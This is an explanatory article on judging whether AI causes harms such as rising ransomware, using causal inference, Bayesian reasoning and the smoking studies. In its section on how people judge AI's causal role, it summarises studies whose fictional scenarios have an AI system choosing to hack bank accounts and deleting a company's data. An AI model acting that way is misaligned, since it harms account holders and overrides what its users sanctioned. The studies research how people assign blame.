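# When to act on evidence that AI is driving a harm, before the cause is confirmed

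## What it means to say that AI is driving a harm

Saying that artificial intelligence (AI) is driving a harm is a claim about causes. The question usually comes up with harms that are older than modern AI, such as cyberattacks, fraud and misinformation. One of them becomes more common as AI systems spread, and someone concludes that AI is the reason. A regulator, company or court must then decide whether to act before the cause is confirmed. Early action can burden a useful technology for a harm that has another source, while delay can let the harm grow. Policymakers call this the "evidence dilemma".

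People usually conclude that AI is driving a harm by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. The strength of the inference depends on the hypothesis, and a claim like "AI is driving ransomware" is vague enough to cover several.

### A ransomware example

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand a payment. In an invented country, the authorities receive reports of 1,000 ransomware attacks a year. Capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, then become widely available, and the number of reports rises to 1,500 a year. At least four explanations could account for the rise:

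- AI agents help attackers, who break into more organisations than they otherwise could.
- A new law obliges victims to report attacks that many of them used to keep quiet.
- Criminal groups that rent out ransomware to other criminals have expanded, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
- Something that nobody has put on the list is responsible.

Criminal groups could also expand because AI agents do work that once required staff, in which case AI would have raised the number of attacks through that expansion. Several explanations can each account for part of the rise.

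Rival explanations like these occur in practice. *The biggest change in ransomware is not simply that attacks are becoming more sophisticated* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that two groups account for a third of ransomware attacks in the United Kingdom, so what happens to a few criminals can change the national total. The article, which draws on data from the security company Cohesity, also describes attackers turning from the United States towards Europe. A European analyst who considered only AI, reporting rules and groups that rent out ransomware would have missed that shift.

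### Five claims that people run together

Someone who blames AI for the rise may have any of these claims in mind:

- The harm has risen.
- Attackers used AI in some of the incidents (an involvement claim).
- There would have been less harm, or less severe harm, without AI (a causal claim).
- A particular AI model or provider contributed.
- A proposed measure would reduce the harm.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Harm can rise without AI, for instance if the rental groups sign up new customers who use ten-year-old methods. The rise itself also needs checking, because 1,500 is the number of reports, and a new reporting duty could increase reports while the number of attacks stayed the same.

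Published statistics often support only the claim that AI was involved. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) describes a survey in which 84% of victims had experienced ransomware attacks that used AI. Victims' answers cannot establish how many of them would have escaped if the attackers had had no AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. That figure rises whenever an existing gang starts to use AI, even if the gang attacks no more often than before.

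*Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, by Saxe, gives a reason to expect AI use without much extra harm. Saxe was responding to predictions that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, would cause a huge increase in attacks. If easy access to new abilities automatically led to attacks, Saxe argues, free chatbots, voice tools and deepfakes would already have caused far more scams and misinformation, but the increase has been much smaller than forecast. Attackers look for the easiest way to get what they want, and for most of them deceptive emails, stolen passwords and well-known software flaws are enough. A reader replied with FBI figures showing that fraud losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Those figures are good evidence that harm has risen, but they don't show whether AI caused the increase, which was Saxe's main concern. Saxe's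 argument also has a gap, since it doesn't cover attackers who were short of skill or staff.

OpenAI's observations, as of late 2025, fit Saxe's account. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who used its models to speed up old methods but gained no new offensive abilities from them. Faster attacks still matter to the causal claim, because a gang that needs half the time for each victim can attack more victims.

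AI can change the harm from cyberattacks by changing the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage each attack does. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separate these four factors and compare each scenario with a baseline. In seven of nine scenarios, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used the best AI available at the time. The estimates come from models rather than recorded attacks, and the researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. Separating the factors is still useful, because a yearly count of attacks will miss AI's effect if AI mainly makes each attack more damaging. AI can also be driving harm in a year when the count is flat, because attacks might have fallen without it, for example after the police broke up a large gang.

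Even if AI did raise the harm, it remains open whose AI did so. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing (sending deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), which they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI's later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes more generally that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation. Records of AI incidents do not always answer this question. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and worked out afresh who had provided each system and who had deployed it (put it to use), rather than relying on the databases' own labels. One database lists the hackers who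 exploited a Meta AI system as its deployers, alongside Meta itself.

Finally, a measure against a provider may fail even if that provider contributed to the harm. A company that discovers an attacker among its customers can cut off access, but the attacker may switch to an open model that runs on the attacker's own computers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* points out. The ban's effect then depends on how much worse the substitute is. A measure can also work even if AI is not driving the harm. If every company in the invented country kept offline copies of its data, ransomware would do less damage whatever caused the rise.

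### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is any measure that a government, court or company takes to reduce a harm or learn more about it. The lightest interventions are duties to log what an AI system did and to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Stronger measures include banning individual accounts, limiting who may use a model, and adding safeguards to the model. The heaviest measures suspend a product or withdraw it from the market.

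These measures depend on different claims. Mandatory logging makes sense as soon as there is a serious suspicion that AI is involved, and the logs may later provide the missing evidence. Banning an account requires evidence about that account, regardless of the national trend. Suspending a product to reduce ransomware makes sense only if AI increased the harm, that product contributed to it, and attackers would not simply switch to another. Even a duty to inform can reduce harm directly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mining companies which found that fewer miners were injured once the law required the companies to report their safety records to investors.

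### Observational evidence

The yearly totals for the invented country are observational evidence, meaning that investigators recorded what happened without controlling which criminals got AI agents. To support a causal claim, investigators must compare the outcome with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the suspected cause. Here, the counterfactual is the number of attacks there would have been in the same country and year if criminals had not had AI agents and everything else had been the same. No one can observe that number. The previous year's total is a good substitute only if nothing else important changed between the two years.

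A confounder may have changed, meaning a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome and so produces a misleading correlation. Suppose that companies in the country moved much of their business online. They would buy more AI tools and also give criminals more targets. AI use and ransomware would then rise together even if no criminal had ever used an AI agent.

A new reporting duty creates a different problem, detection bias, which is an apparent rise in a harm that comes from looking harder or reporting more. In one study, people who had started taking statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, seemed to develop diabetes more often. Núñez and Matthews (2025) explain in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* that doctors may see patients on a new drug more often and so test them more, and some of the extra diabetes may have begun before they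 took the drug. The bias is weakest for outcomes that are hard to miss, so it barely affects counts of deaths from all causes, while counts of headaches are very vulnerable to it.

The same pattern should hold for ransomware. An attack that closes a hospital will be noticed whatever the reporting rules are, but a small firm that quietly pays the ransom may be counted only if the law requires it to report. The new reporting duty would be a more likely explanation for the rise from 1,000 to 1,500 if the increase were mostly small cases than if hospitals and ports were closing more often. AI could also cause this bias, since defenders who use AI tools may find intrusions they would previously have missed.

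Causal confirmation is evidence good enough to rule out the serious rival explanations. It can come from experiments, from incidents that investigators trace step by step, or from quasi-experiments. A quasi-experiment compares exposed and unexposed groups using an event outside the investigator's control, such as a staggered release.

### Perpetrators and trends

In cybersecurity, "attribution" usually means naming the people behind an attack. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes an operation by the 3AM ransomware group in which a human operator did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. An investigation like this can identify a gang and establish that it used AI, but it cannot explain why a whole country had more attacks than the year before, because the other attacks may have had different origins.

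According to ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "detection" to mean demonstrating that a system has changed, without giving reasons, and "attribution" to mean identifying the causes of the change. The American Meteorological Society's *Climate change detection* adds that attribution includes testing competing hypotheses. By that standard, a police force that traces ten attacks to a gang with AI agents has attributed those attacks, but to attribute the trend it would also have to test the reporting law and the rental groups as explanations.

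### How people judge AI's causal role

People do not always have a counterfactual in mind when they call something a cause. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two families of theories. On dependency theories, an event is a cause only if it made a difference to the outcome. On process theories, a cause passes something physical along a path to the outcome, as one domino does when it knocks over the next. The causal claim about AI is about dependency, but ordinary judgements mix in other things. The study asked 90 people in the United Kingdom about a man who instructs another man to attack a woman, who then dies. Participants gave the attacker an average causal share of 58 out of 100 and the instigator 42, although the attacker had testified that he would not have acted without the instruction.

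Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put an AI system into such a chain. In five online experiments, people in the United Kingdom and the United States read a fictional story in which a user speaks to an AI system and the system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far each party caused the losses, how blameworthy it was and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party, so that a low number marks a party whose contribution seemed necessary. The second experiment varied who chose to do what:

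| Who chose | User as cause | AI as cause | Losses likely without user | Losses likely without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

Participants rated whichever party had chosen the harmful means as more of a cause. In the first row, where the user ordered the hacking, they thought the losses about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. Cheung and colleagues had found the reverse with two humans, when participants rated the instigator as less of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI system as less free than a person to depart from its instructions.

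When the story's roles were swapped, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants rated the human as the greater cause in both variants tested. When the story included a developer who had skipped the safety tests or ignored their results, participants rated the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The stories were fictional and spelled out what each party contributed, which is rarely clear in real incidents, so the exact ratings may not carry over. But when survey respondents or jurors name AI as the cause of an attack, they may be judging who made the harmful choice, which is a poor guide to how many attacks would have happened without AI.

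Judgements of fault can shift in a similar way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American mock jurors cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as an AI system that deleted a company's data. About 36% of the jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again on the same facts. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed the system. Some of this increase is expected, because everyone else's share grows when one party is removed, but in 26 judgements the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would explain.

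## Inference to the best explanation and its limits

Anyone who blames AI for the invented country's extra ransomware reports is reasoning from an effect to a cause. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have debated when this kind of reasoning justifies belief.

### The form of the inference

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he described it this way. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. In the invented country, C is the jump in reports and A is the hypothesis that AI agents help attackers.

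Abduction supports only a suspicion that a hypothesis is true, because Peirce placed it at the stage where investigators form hypotheses, before they test them. A stronger conclusion would be unjustified, since the same reasoning can support contradictory hypotheses equally well. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a flame that goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning substances combine with oxygen explains this, but so does the rival theory that they release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no air to receive it.

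In 1965 Gilbert Harman, who coined the name "inference to the best explanation", added the comparison with rival hypotheses and drew the stronger conclusion that the best one is true. People compare hypotheses by asking which is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more and which is less ad hoc (less tailored to the facts it has to explain). Harman also required them to be able to reject all the alternatives. This requirement is demanding, and *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that in typical cases nobody can meet it.

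Peter Lipton developed the most influential account since Harman's in his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991, revised 2004). He described investigators as first generating a limited set of competing explanations and then inferring the best of them. In an article of the same title, Lipton (2000) added that the best explanation must be "sufficiently good", since scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the available hypotheses.

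Lipton also distinguished two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably correct, while the "loveliest" is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct but explains very little. Lipton thought the rule should be about loveliness, because telling people to infer the likeliest explanation gives them almost no help in working out which one that is. He claimed that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

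Loveliness can be a misleading guide. AI is a lovely explanation of recent trends because a single new technology would account for more ransomware, fraud and misinformation at once, and it is easy to imagine how. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, rejects Lipton's conception. As Dellsén reports, Elliott compares two explanations of why people can see very distant stars. The accepted explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the light has had time to arrive. The other, inspired by creationism, is that the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. The creationist explanation, if true, would make the starlight just as understandable. It is less credible because it clashes with background knowledge and needs a changing speed of light, adjusted to fit the data.

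### Which explanatory virtues bear on truth

Most philosophers therefore judge explanations by a list of "explanatory virtues". The usual ones do not all count as evidence in the same way:

| Virtue | What a better explanation does | Bearing on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Accounts for more kinds of facts | Raises the probability if the facts are of different kinds and the rivals are otherwise equal |
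| Precision | Fits the facts in finer detail | Raises the probability if the details turn out right, but each added detail is another way to be wrong |
| Mechanism | Identifies the process that links cause and effect | Helps if there is evidence that the process operates |
| Simplicity | Assumes fewer new things or causes | Depends on the subject |
| Fit with background knowledge | Agrees with what people already have good reason to believe | Raises the probability, provided that the background beliefs are true |

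The case for favoring explanations with wider scope is the clearest. Suppose that AI agents and the reporting law are equally probable at the start and that either would explain the increase in reports. Attacks then begin to close hospitals more often. AI agents would cause this by strengthening attackers, but a reporting law would not, so AI becomes more probable relative to the law. Dellsén derives this from the rules of probability and stresses that the second fact must be of a different kind from the first. Another month of high report counts would hardly help, because a reporting law would produce those too.

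Simplicity is a less dependable guide. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of inference to the best explanation, pointed out that a general preference for simple theories assumes that the world contains few things, which nobody can know in advance. The biologist Francis Crick thought simplicity was a useful tool in physics but a dangerous one in biology. Dellsén concludes that its value depends on what sort of explanation the subject is likely to need. Crime can rise for several reasons at once, so an analyst should not count simplicity in favour of the hypothesis that AI caused the whole rise. That hypothesis is still tempting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), experiments by Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations.

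A more detailed explanation can also seem better without being more probable. "AI agents caused the rise by speeding up phishing" cannot be more probable than "AI agents caused the rise", because the longer claim is true only if the shorter one is. Other virtues are merely practical. A testable theory is easier to check, but that does not make it more likely to pass. *Can there be a bayesian explanationism?* argues similarly that several virtues on the popular lists make a hypothesis more informative without giving any reason to believe it.

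### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's most influential objection, from 1989, applies even to investigators who rank explanations perfectly. It has three premises:

1. The rule selects from the explanations that someone has proposed.
2. Coming top of that list shows only that a hypothesis is better than the others on it.
3. Investigators usually have no good reason to think that the true explanation is on the list.

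The rule may therefore lead them to believe the best of a bad lot. For example, Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of how living things inherit traits. The chromosome theory, which explains inheritance better, did not exist until the early twentieth century. The European analyst who overlooked the attackers' move away from the United States would likewise be choosing from a set of explanations that lacked a better one.

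Lipton suggested completing the list by adding the hypothesis that none of the others is true. One of the hypotheses must then be correct, but the new one is hardly an explanation. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén gives the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "It was not a burglary" explains none of this, so burglary is automatically the better explanation, as nearly any hypothesis would be when compared with its own denial. In the ransomware case, "something other than AI" is also a poor explanation, but it may well be more probable than AI.

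Lipton also challenged the third premise. He argued that people can rank explanations reliably only if most of their background theories are true, and that they arrived at those theories by earlier inferences of the same kind. Good rankers must therefore also be good at thinking of true hypotheses. Dellsén answers that people can rank explanations well relative to false background theories. For example, geologists wrongly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because the accepted geophysics implied that continents could not move so fast. Their ranking was sensible given those beliefs.

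Other philosophers accept the premises but draw a weaker conclusion. Theo Kuipers proposed concluding only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals, and Dellsén only that it is more likely to be true than they are. Neither conclusion requires the truth to be on the list, so the objection no longer applies. But a comparative conclusion is often too weak to use. A government that wants to restrict AI agents because of ransomware needs to know how probable it is that AI is responsible, not just that AI is a more likely explanation than the reporting law.

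### When the best explanation is still improbable

Even if the true explanation is on the list, the best-ranked one may be more likely false than true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how this can happen. An analyst gives each hypothesis a prior, its probability before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, the hypothesis's probability after the evidence, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products across all the hypotheses.

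Suppose that an analyst in the invented country asks which explanation is the main cause of the rise, so that only one answer can be right. The numbers are illustrative:

| Main cause of the rise | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Reporting law | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Criminal expansion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Something unlisted | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
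| Total | 1.0 | | 0.35 | 1 (before rounding) |

AI agents are the best explanation, well ahead of either named rival, but the probability that AI is not the main cause is still 0.57. Someone who used Harman's rule to conclude that AI was the main cause would probably be wrong.

The comparison between the named explanations is much more secure than the 0.43 posterior for AI, because nobody can confidently say how probable the rise would be under causes nobody has thought of. If the likelihood for "something unlisted" were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the posterior for AI would fall to 0.37, but AI would still be five thirds as probable as the reporting law. Dellsén therefore thinks the standard form of the inference can support only comparisons.

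The priors are also less neutral than they look. Giving the three named causes 0.3 each follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to competing hypotheses when there is no reason to favour one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. An analyst might split criminal expansion into "the rental groups recruited more customers" and "foreign gangs moved in". If the four named causes then get 0.225 each, and both kinds of expansion keep the likelihood of 0.3, the posterior for AI drops from 0.43 to 0.34, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about ransomware.

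### What one new observation does

Lipton thought that many good inferences depend on a contrast. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and look for a cause that made the difference. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital where almost all the cases were in one of two maternity wards. Semmelweis could therefore discard explanations that applied equally to both wards, such as "epidemic influences" in the surrounding districts. He found that medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women only in the ward with more fever. The hypothesis that the students were infecting the women explained this contrast, and also explained why the fever there subsided when he had the students disinfect their hands.

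Suppose that ransomware reports also rose by half in a neighbouring country that had not changed its reporting rules. If the law were the main cause at home, the neighbour's rise would be a coincidence, so the analyst cuts the likelihood for the reporting law from 0.3 to 0.05. The other likelihoods can stay the same if the other explanations make the neighbour's rise about equally probable, because a common factor cancels out. The products are now 0.15, 0.015, 0.09 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.275, gives posteriors of 0.55 for AI, 0.05 for the reporting law, 0.33 for criminal expansion and 0.07 for something unlisted.

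AI is now more likely than not to be the main cause because the observation, which had nothing to do with AI, made a rival explanation less likely. The probability that criminal expansion is the main cause rose in the same proportion, so the odds between it and AI have not changed. To distinguish between the two, the analyst would need a comparison in which criminals had AI agents but the rental groups had not grown, or the reverse.

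### The conflict with Bayesian updating

Van Fraassen argued that explanation adds either nothing to Bayesian reasoning or something harmful. Under the Bayesian rule, people who learn some evidence should give each hypothesis the probability they had previously given it on the supposition of that evidence. If being the best explanation counts for something extra, the best hypothesis must get a higher probability than this rule gives it. But anyone who departs from the rule in a way that others can predict will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

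The ransomware example shows how the loss comes about. Suppose the analyst adds a bonus of 0.1 to AI's product in the first calculation because AI is the best explanation. The product becomes 0.25, the total 0.45 and the posterior 0.56. Before the figures come out, the analyst sells a bookmaker a £43 ticket that pays £100 if AI proves to be the main cause. They agree to cancel the sale if reports do not rise. The analyst considers £43 fair because the probability that AI is the main cause, if reports rise, is 0.43. Reports do rise, and the analyst adds the bonus, now considers £56 fair, and buys an identical ticket from the bookmaker at that price. The tickets cancel out, so the analyst has lost £13 whatever caused the rise. With a small extra bet on whether reports will rise, the bookmaker can make sure that the analyst also loses if they do not.

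Samir Okasha replied that explanatory reasoning needs no bonus, because it is a way of doing what Bayes' theorem requires. In his example, recounted by Dellsén, a doctor examining an injured child diagnoses a torn ligament rather than a pulled muscle, because children often tear ligaments and rarely pull muscles, and because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. The first reason is a judgement about priors and the second about likelihoods. People who could not put numbers on either can still reach the Bayesian answer by asking which diagnosis explains the symptoms better.

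Henderson (2014), in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, defends a closely related view, on which good explanations get higher probabilities without anyone deciding to favour them. Her main example is the apparent backward motion of the planets. Copernicus could explain it from the core of his theory, in which the Earth moves too, while Ptolemy relied more on auxiliary assumptions. If adjusting a theory's auxiliary assumptions can make it fit almost any observation, the theory gives no particular observation a high likelihood. The same is true of a loose claim like "AI is changing ransomware". If its supporters would have accepted a rise, a fall or no change in the count as consistent with it, a rise is weak evidence for it.

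These replies have drawbacks. The dominant version of Bayesianism lets people start with any priors that obey the laws of probability, so nothing obliges them to favour good explanations. Weisberg (2009), in *Locating IBE in the bayesian framework*, argues that van Fraassen's argument therefore causes more trouble than most advocates of combining the two approaches admit. Lange objects that under Okasha's strategy, explanatory quality is no longer a separate reason for belief. That matters to the philosophical theory but little to a regulator, who needs a reasonable probability and can do without a special role for explanation.

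Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on abduction, defends giving the best explanation a bonus. He accepts that this exposes people to losing bets, but thinks other benefits can outweigh that. In his computer simulations, agents estimated a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly. Those who gave the bonus reached high confidence in the true hypothesis much faster than strict Bayesians, but they also gave high probabilities to false hypotheses more often. Dellsén doubts that the advantage carries over to ordinary research, where nobody can correct a mistake by tossing the coin again. With annual ransomware totals, for example, it might take years to collect enough data to overturn a wrong conclusion that AI was driving the harm. An analyst should therefore leave out the bonus, particularly for a hypothesis as attractive as the one that AI is responsible.

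### Causes that combine

Because the calculation was about the main cause, it had to treat the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but real causes seldom exclude one another. Henderson (2022), in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Bayesianism and the problem of logical constraints*, points out that a single-cause hypothesis can compete with one that combines several causes, even though the two do not contradict each other. Harman makes the same point in *Competition for Evidential Support* and calls the question of when hypotheses compete an unsolved problem for inference to the best explanation.

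So AI and the reporting law may both have contributed to the rise. Suppose the invented country had 2,000 attacks in the first year and victims reported half of them, which gives the 1,000 reports. AI agents then raised the number of attacks by a fifth, to 2,400, while the new law raised the share that victims reported from 50% to 62.5%. Together they produce 1,500 reports. Without AI there would have been 1,250, and without the law 1,200.

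By this counterfactual test, AI accounts for 250 of the 500 extra reports and the law for 300. The total exceeds 500 because some of the attacks that AI made possible were reported only because of the law. An analyst who insisted on one main cause of the extra reports would name the law and miss that AI accounts for all of the increase in actual attacks.

The more useful quantity is therefore AI's share of the rise, measured where possible in attacks or damage rather than reports. This share is easy to confuse with the posterior. A posterior of 0.43 means there is a 43% probability that AI is the main cause, not that AI caused 43% of the rise. An analyst could be almost certain that AI caused a tenth of the rise, or quite unsure whether it caused most of the rise or none of it.

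### When the inference earns belief

Lipton and others hoped that requiring an explanation to be "good enough" would keep people from accepting the best of a bad lot. Dellsén objects that scientists have often accepted explanations that seemed good enough and later proved false. He proposes instead that belief in the best explanation becomes justified over time, as different kinds of evidence accumulate that other hypotheses would struggle to explain together, and as repeated, serious attempts to find a better explanation fail. For ransomware, a serious attempt means asking police forces, insurers and people who doubt the role of AI what else changed that year.

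Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, also places the inference late in an investigation. His version of the rule allows it only when people have particular justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. An official who sees the national total for the first time does not yet have those justified beliefs.

The conclusion should also hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. The posterior of 0.55 that followed the news from the neighbouring country is not that robust. If the likelihood of the rise under AI were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the posterior would be 0.49. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so the evidence would justify treating AI as the leading hypothesis but not yet believing that it was the main cause.

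A weaker conclusion may be justified sooner. Dellsén notes that the four leading explanations of how life began differ on which nucleic acid came first, but all imply that some nucleic acid did. Scientists can be confident of that shared claim without choosing among the explanations. In the invented country, the AI-agent and criminal-expansion explanations both imply that criminals attacked more often. After the news from the neighbouring country, their combined probability is 0.87. The authorities would then have good grounds to believe that ransomware attacks had increased, and that the extra reports were not just an effect of the new law, though they would not yet know what role AI played.

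## Evidence that would confirm or refute a causal claim

The most direct test of a causal claim is a randomised experiment. Researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the suspected cause, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Nobody can do this for the invented country's ransomware, because it would mean giving AI agents to a random half of its criminals. Public policy often faces this obstacle. For example, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* notes that assigning nursing homes to for-profit owners at random would be neither ethical nor feasible. Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, had the same problem with smoking and still established that it causes disease.

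### Smoking and lung cancer

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, which would be detection bias. Others suspected car exhaust, and *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that men, who had most of the cancers, also breathed more exhaust. The death rate had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, which was already evidence that better diagnosis did not explain the whole rise.

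*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and about the same age who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

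Nearly all the men smoked, 99.7% of the cancer patients and 95.8% of the others, but the odds ratio, (647 × 27) ÷ (2 × 622), is about 14. For a rare disease, that is roughly how many times as likely smokers are to get it as non-smokers, though the estimate is imprecise because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers. The cancer patients who smoked also tended to smoke more, with 26.0% having at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other smokers.

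Doll and Hill then tested other explanations for their result. The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer and might have recorded heavier smoking for those patients. But 209 patients thought to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. Patients with other chest diseases did not report unusually heavy smoking either, which made it unlikely that people with a cough were exaggerating. The cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the habit always came before the symptoms.

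Two findings did not fit well with the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, and lung cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption. The national totals alone would have been weak evidence that cigarettes were the cause.

A cohort study avoids the problem of memory by recording people's exposure first and then waiting to see who falls ill. In October 1951, Doll and Hill sent questionnaires to all the doctors on the British Medical Register. About 40,700 replied, according to The Clinical Times' *British Doctors Study (Doll and Hill prospective cohort)*, and the researchers tracked their deaths. Hill reported in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors a year, compared with 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24,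 and 2.27 for 25 or more.

Other researchers found the same pattern. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the American government's 1964 review gave a combined odds ratio of 5.4 across 25 case-control studies. In seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A sceptic could still suppose that a hidden factor, such as a gene, made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the link.

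Suppose that smoking is harmless and the hidden factor does all the damage. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the factor and *q* the share of non-smokers who have it. People with the factor get lung cancer at rate *a*, and people without it at a lower rate *b*. The ratio of the smokers' cancer rate to the non-smokers' is then

[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] ÷ [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*].

This ratio equals *p* ÷ *q* when *b* is zero and moves closer to 1 as *b* grows, so it can never exceed *p* ÷ *q*. Smokers' death rate from lung cancer was about nine times that of non-smokers, so to explain this, the hidden factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it. The factor would also have to multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Hill argued that anything so closely tied to smoking "should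 be easily detectable". He was more cautious about coronary thrombosis, where smokers' death rate was at most double that of non-smokers, because diet or lack of exercise could more easily account for a difference that small.

Most claims about AI involve small ratios. Suppose that firms in regions where AI agents are popular suffer 1.5 times as many attacks as firms elsewhere. If attackers hit only firms that sell online, and 60% of firms in those regions do so against 40% elsewhere, online selling accounts for the whole difference. Few confounders can be ruled out by Cornfield's argument when the ratio is this small, so investigators need a study design that removes confounding.

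### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill's 1965 lecture set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* remarks that the lecture became famous as a checklist, which Hill never intended. He thought none of the nine was necessary or could settle the matter. He meant them to help people decide whether another explanation was equally likely or better, which makes them a guide to inference to the best explanation.

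| Viewpoint | Question | Usefulness for AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the harm many times as common among the exposed? | Good, but the ratios are usually small |
| Consistency | Do different people, places and methods give the same result? | Good |
| Specificity | Is the link limited to certain people and certain harms? | Poor for AI as a whole, better for one kind of use |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Good, if people know when use began and not just the release date |
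| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Good, if someone has measured use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Poor, because mechanisms are easy to imagine |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit the other known facts about the harm? | Good |
| Experiment | Does the harm fall when the exposure is reduced? | Good, unless attackers find a substitute |
| Analogy | Have similar exposures caused similar harms? | Poor, because earlier technologies differ in many ways |

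Hill gave most weight to consistent results when they came from different methods, because repeating one method repeats its faults. He gave the example of a study that asks ulcer patients about recent crises at home and compares them with hernia patients. Someone with a crisis at home can put off a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer, so the ulcer patients would report more crises however often researchers repeated the study, even if crises did not cause ulcers. Similarly, ten surveys in which security companies question their own customers might all share one bias.

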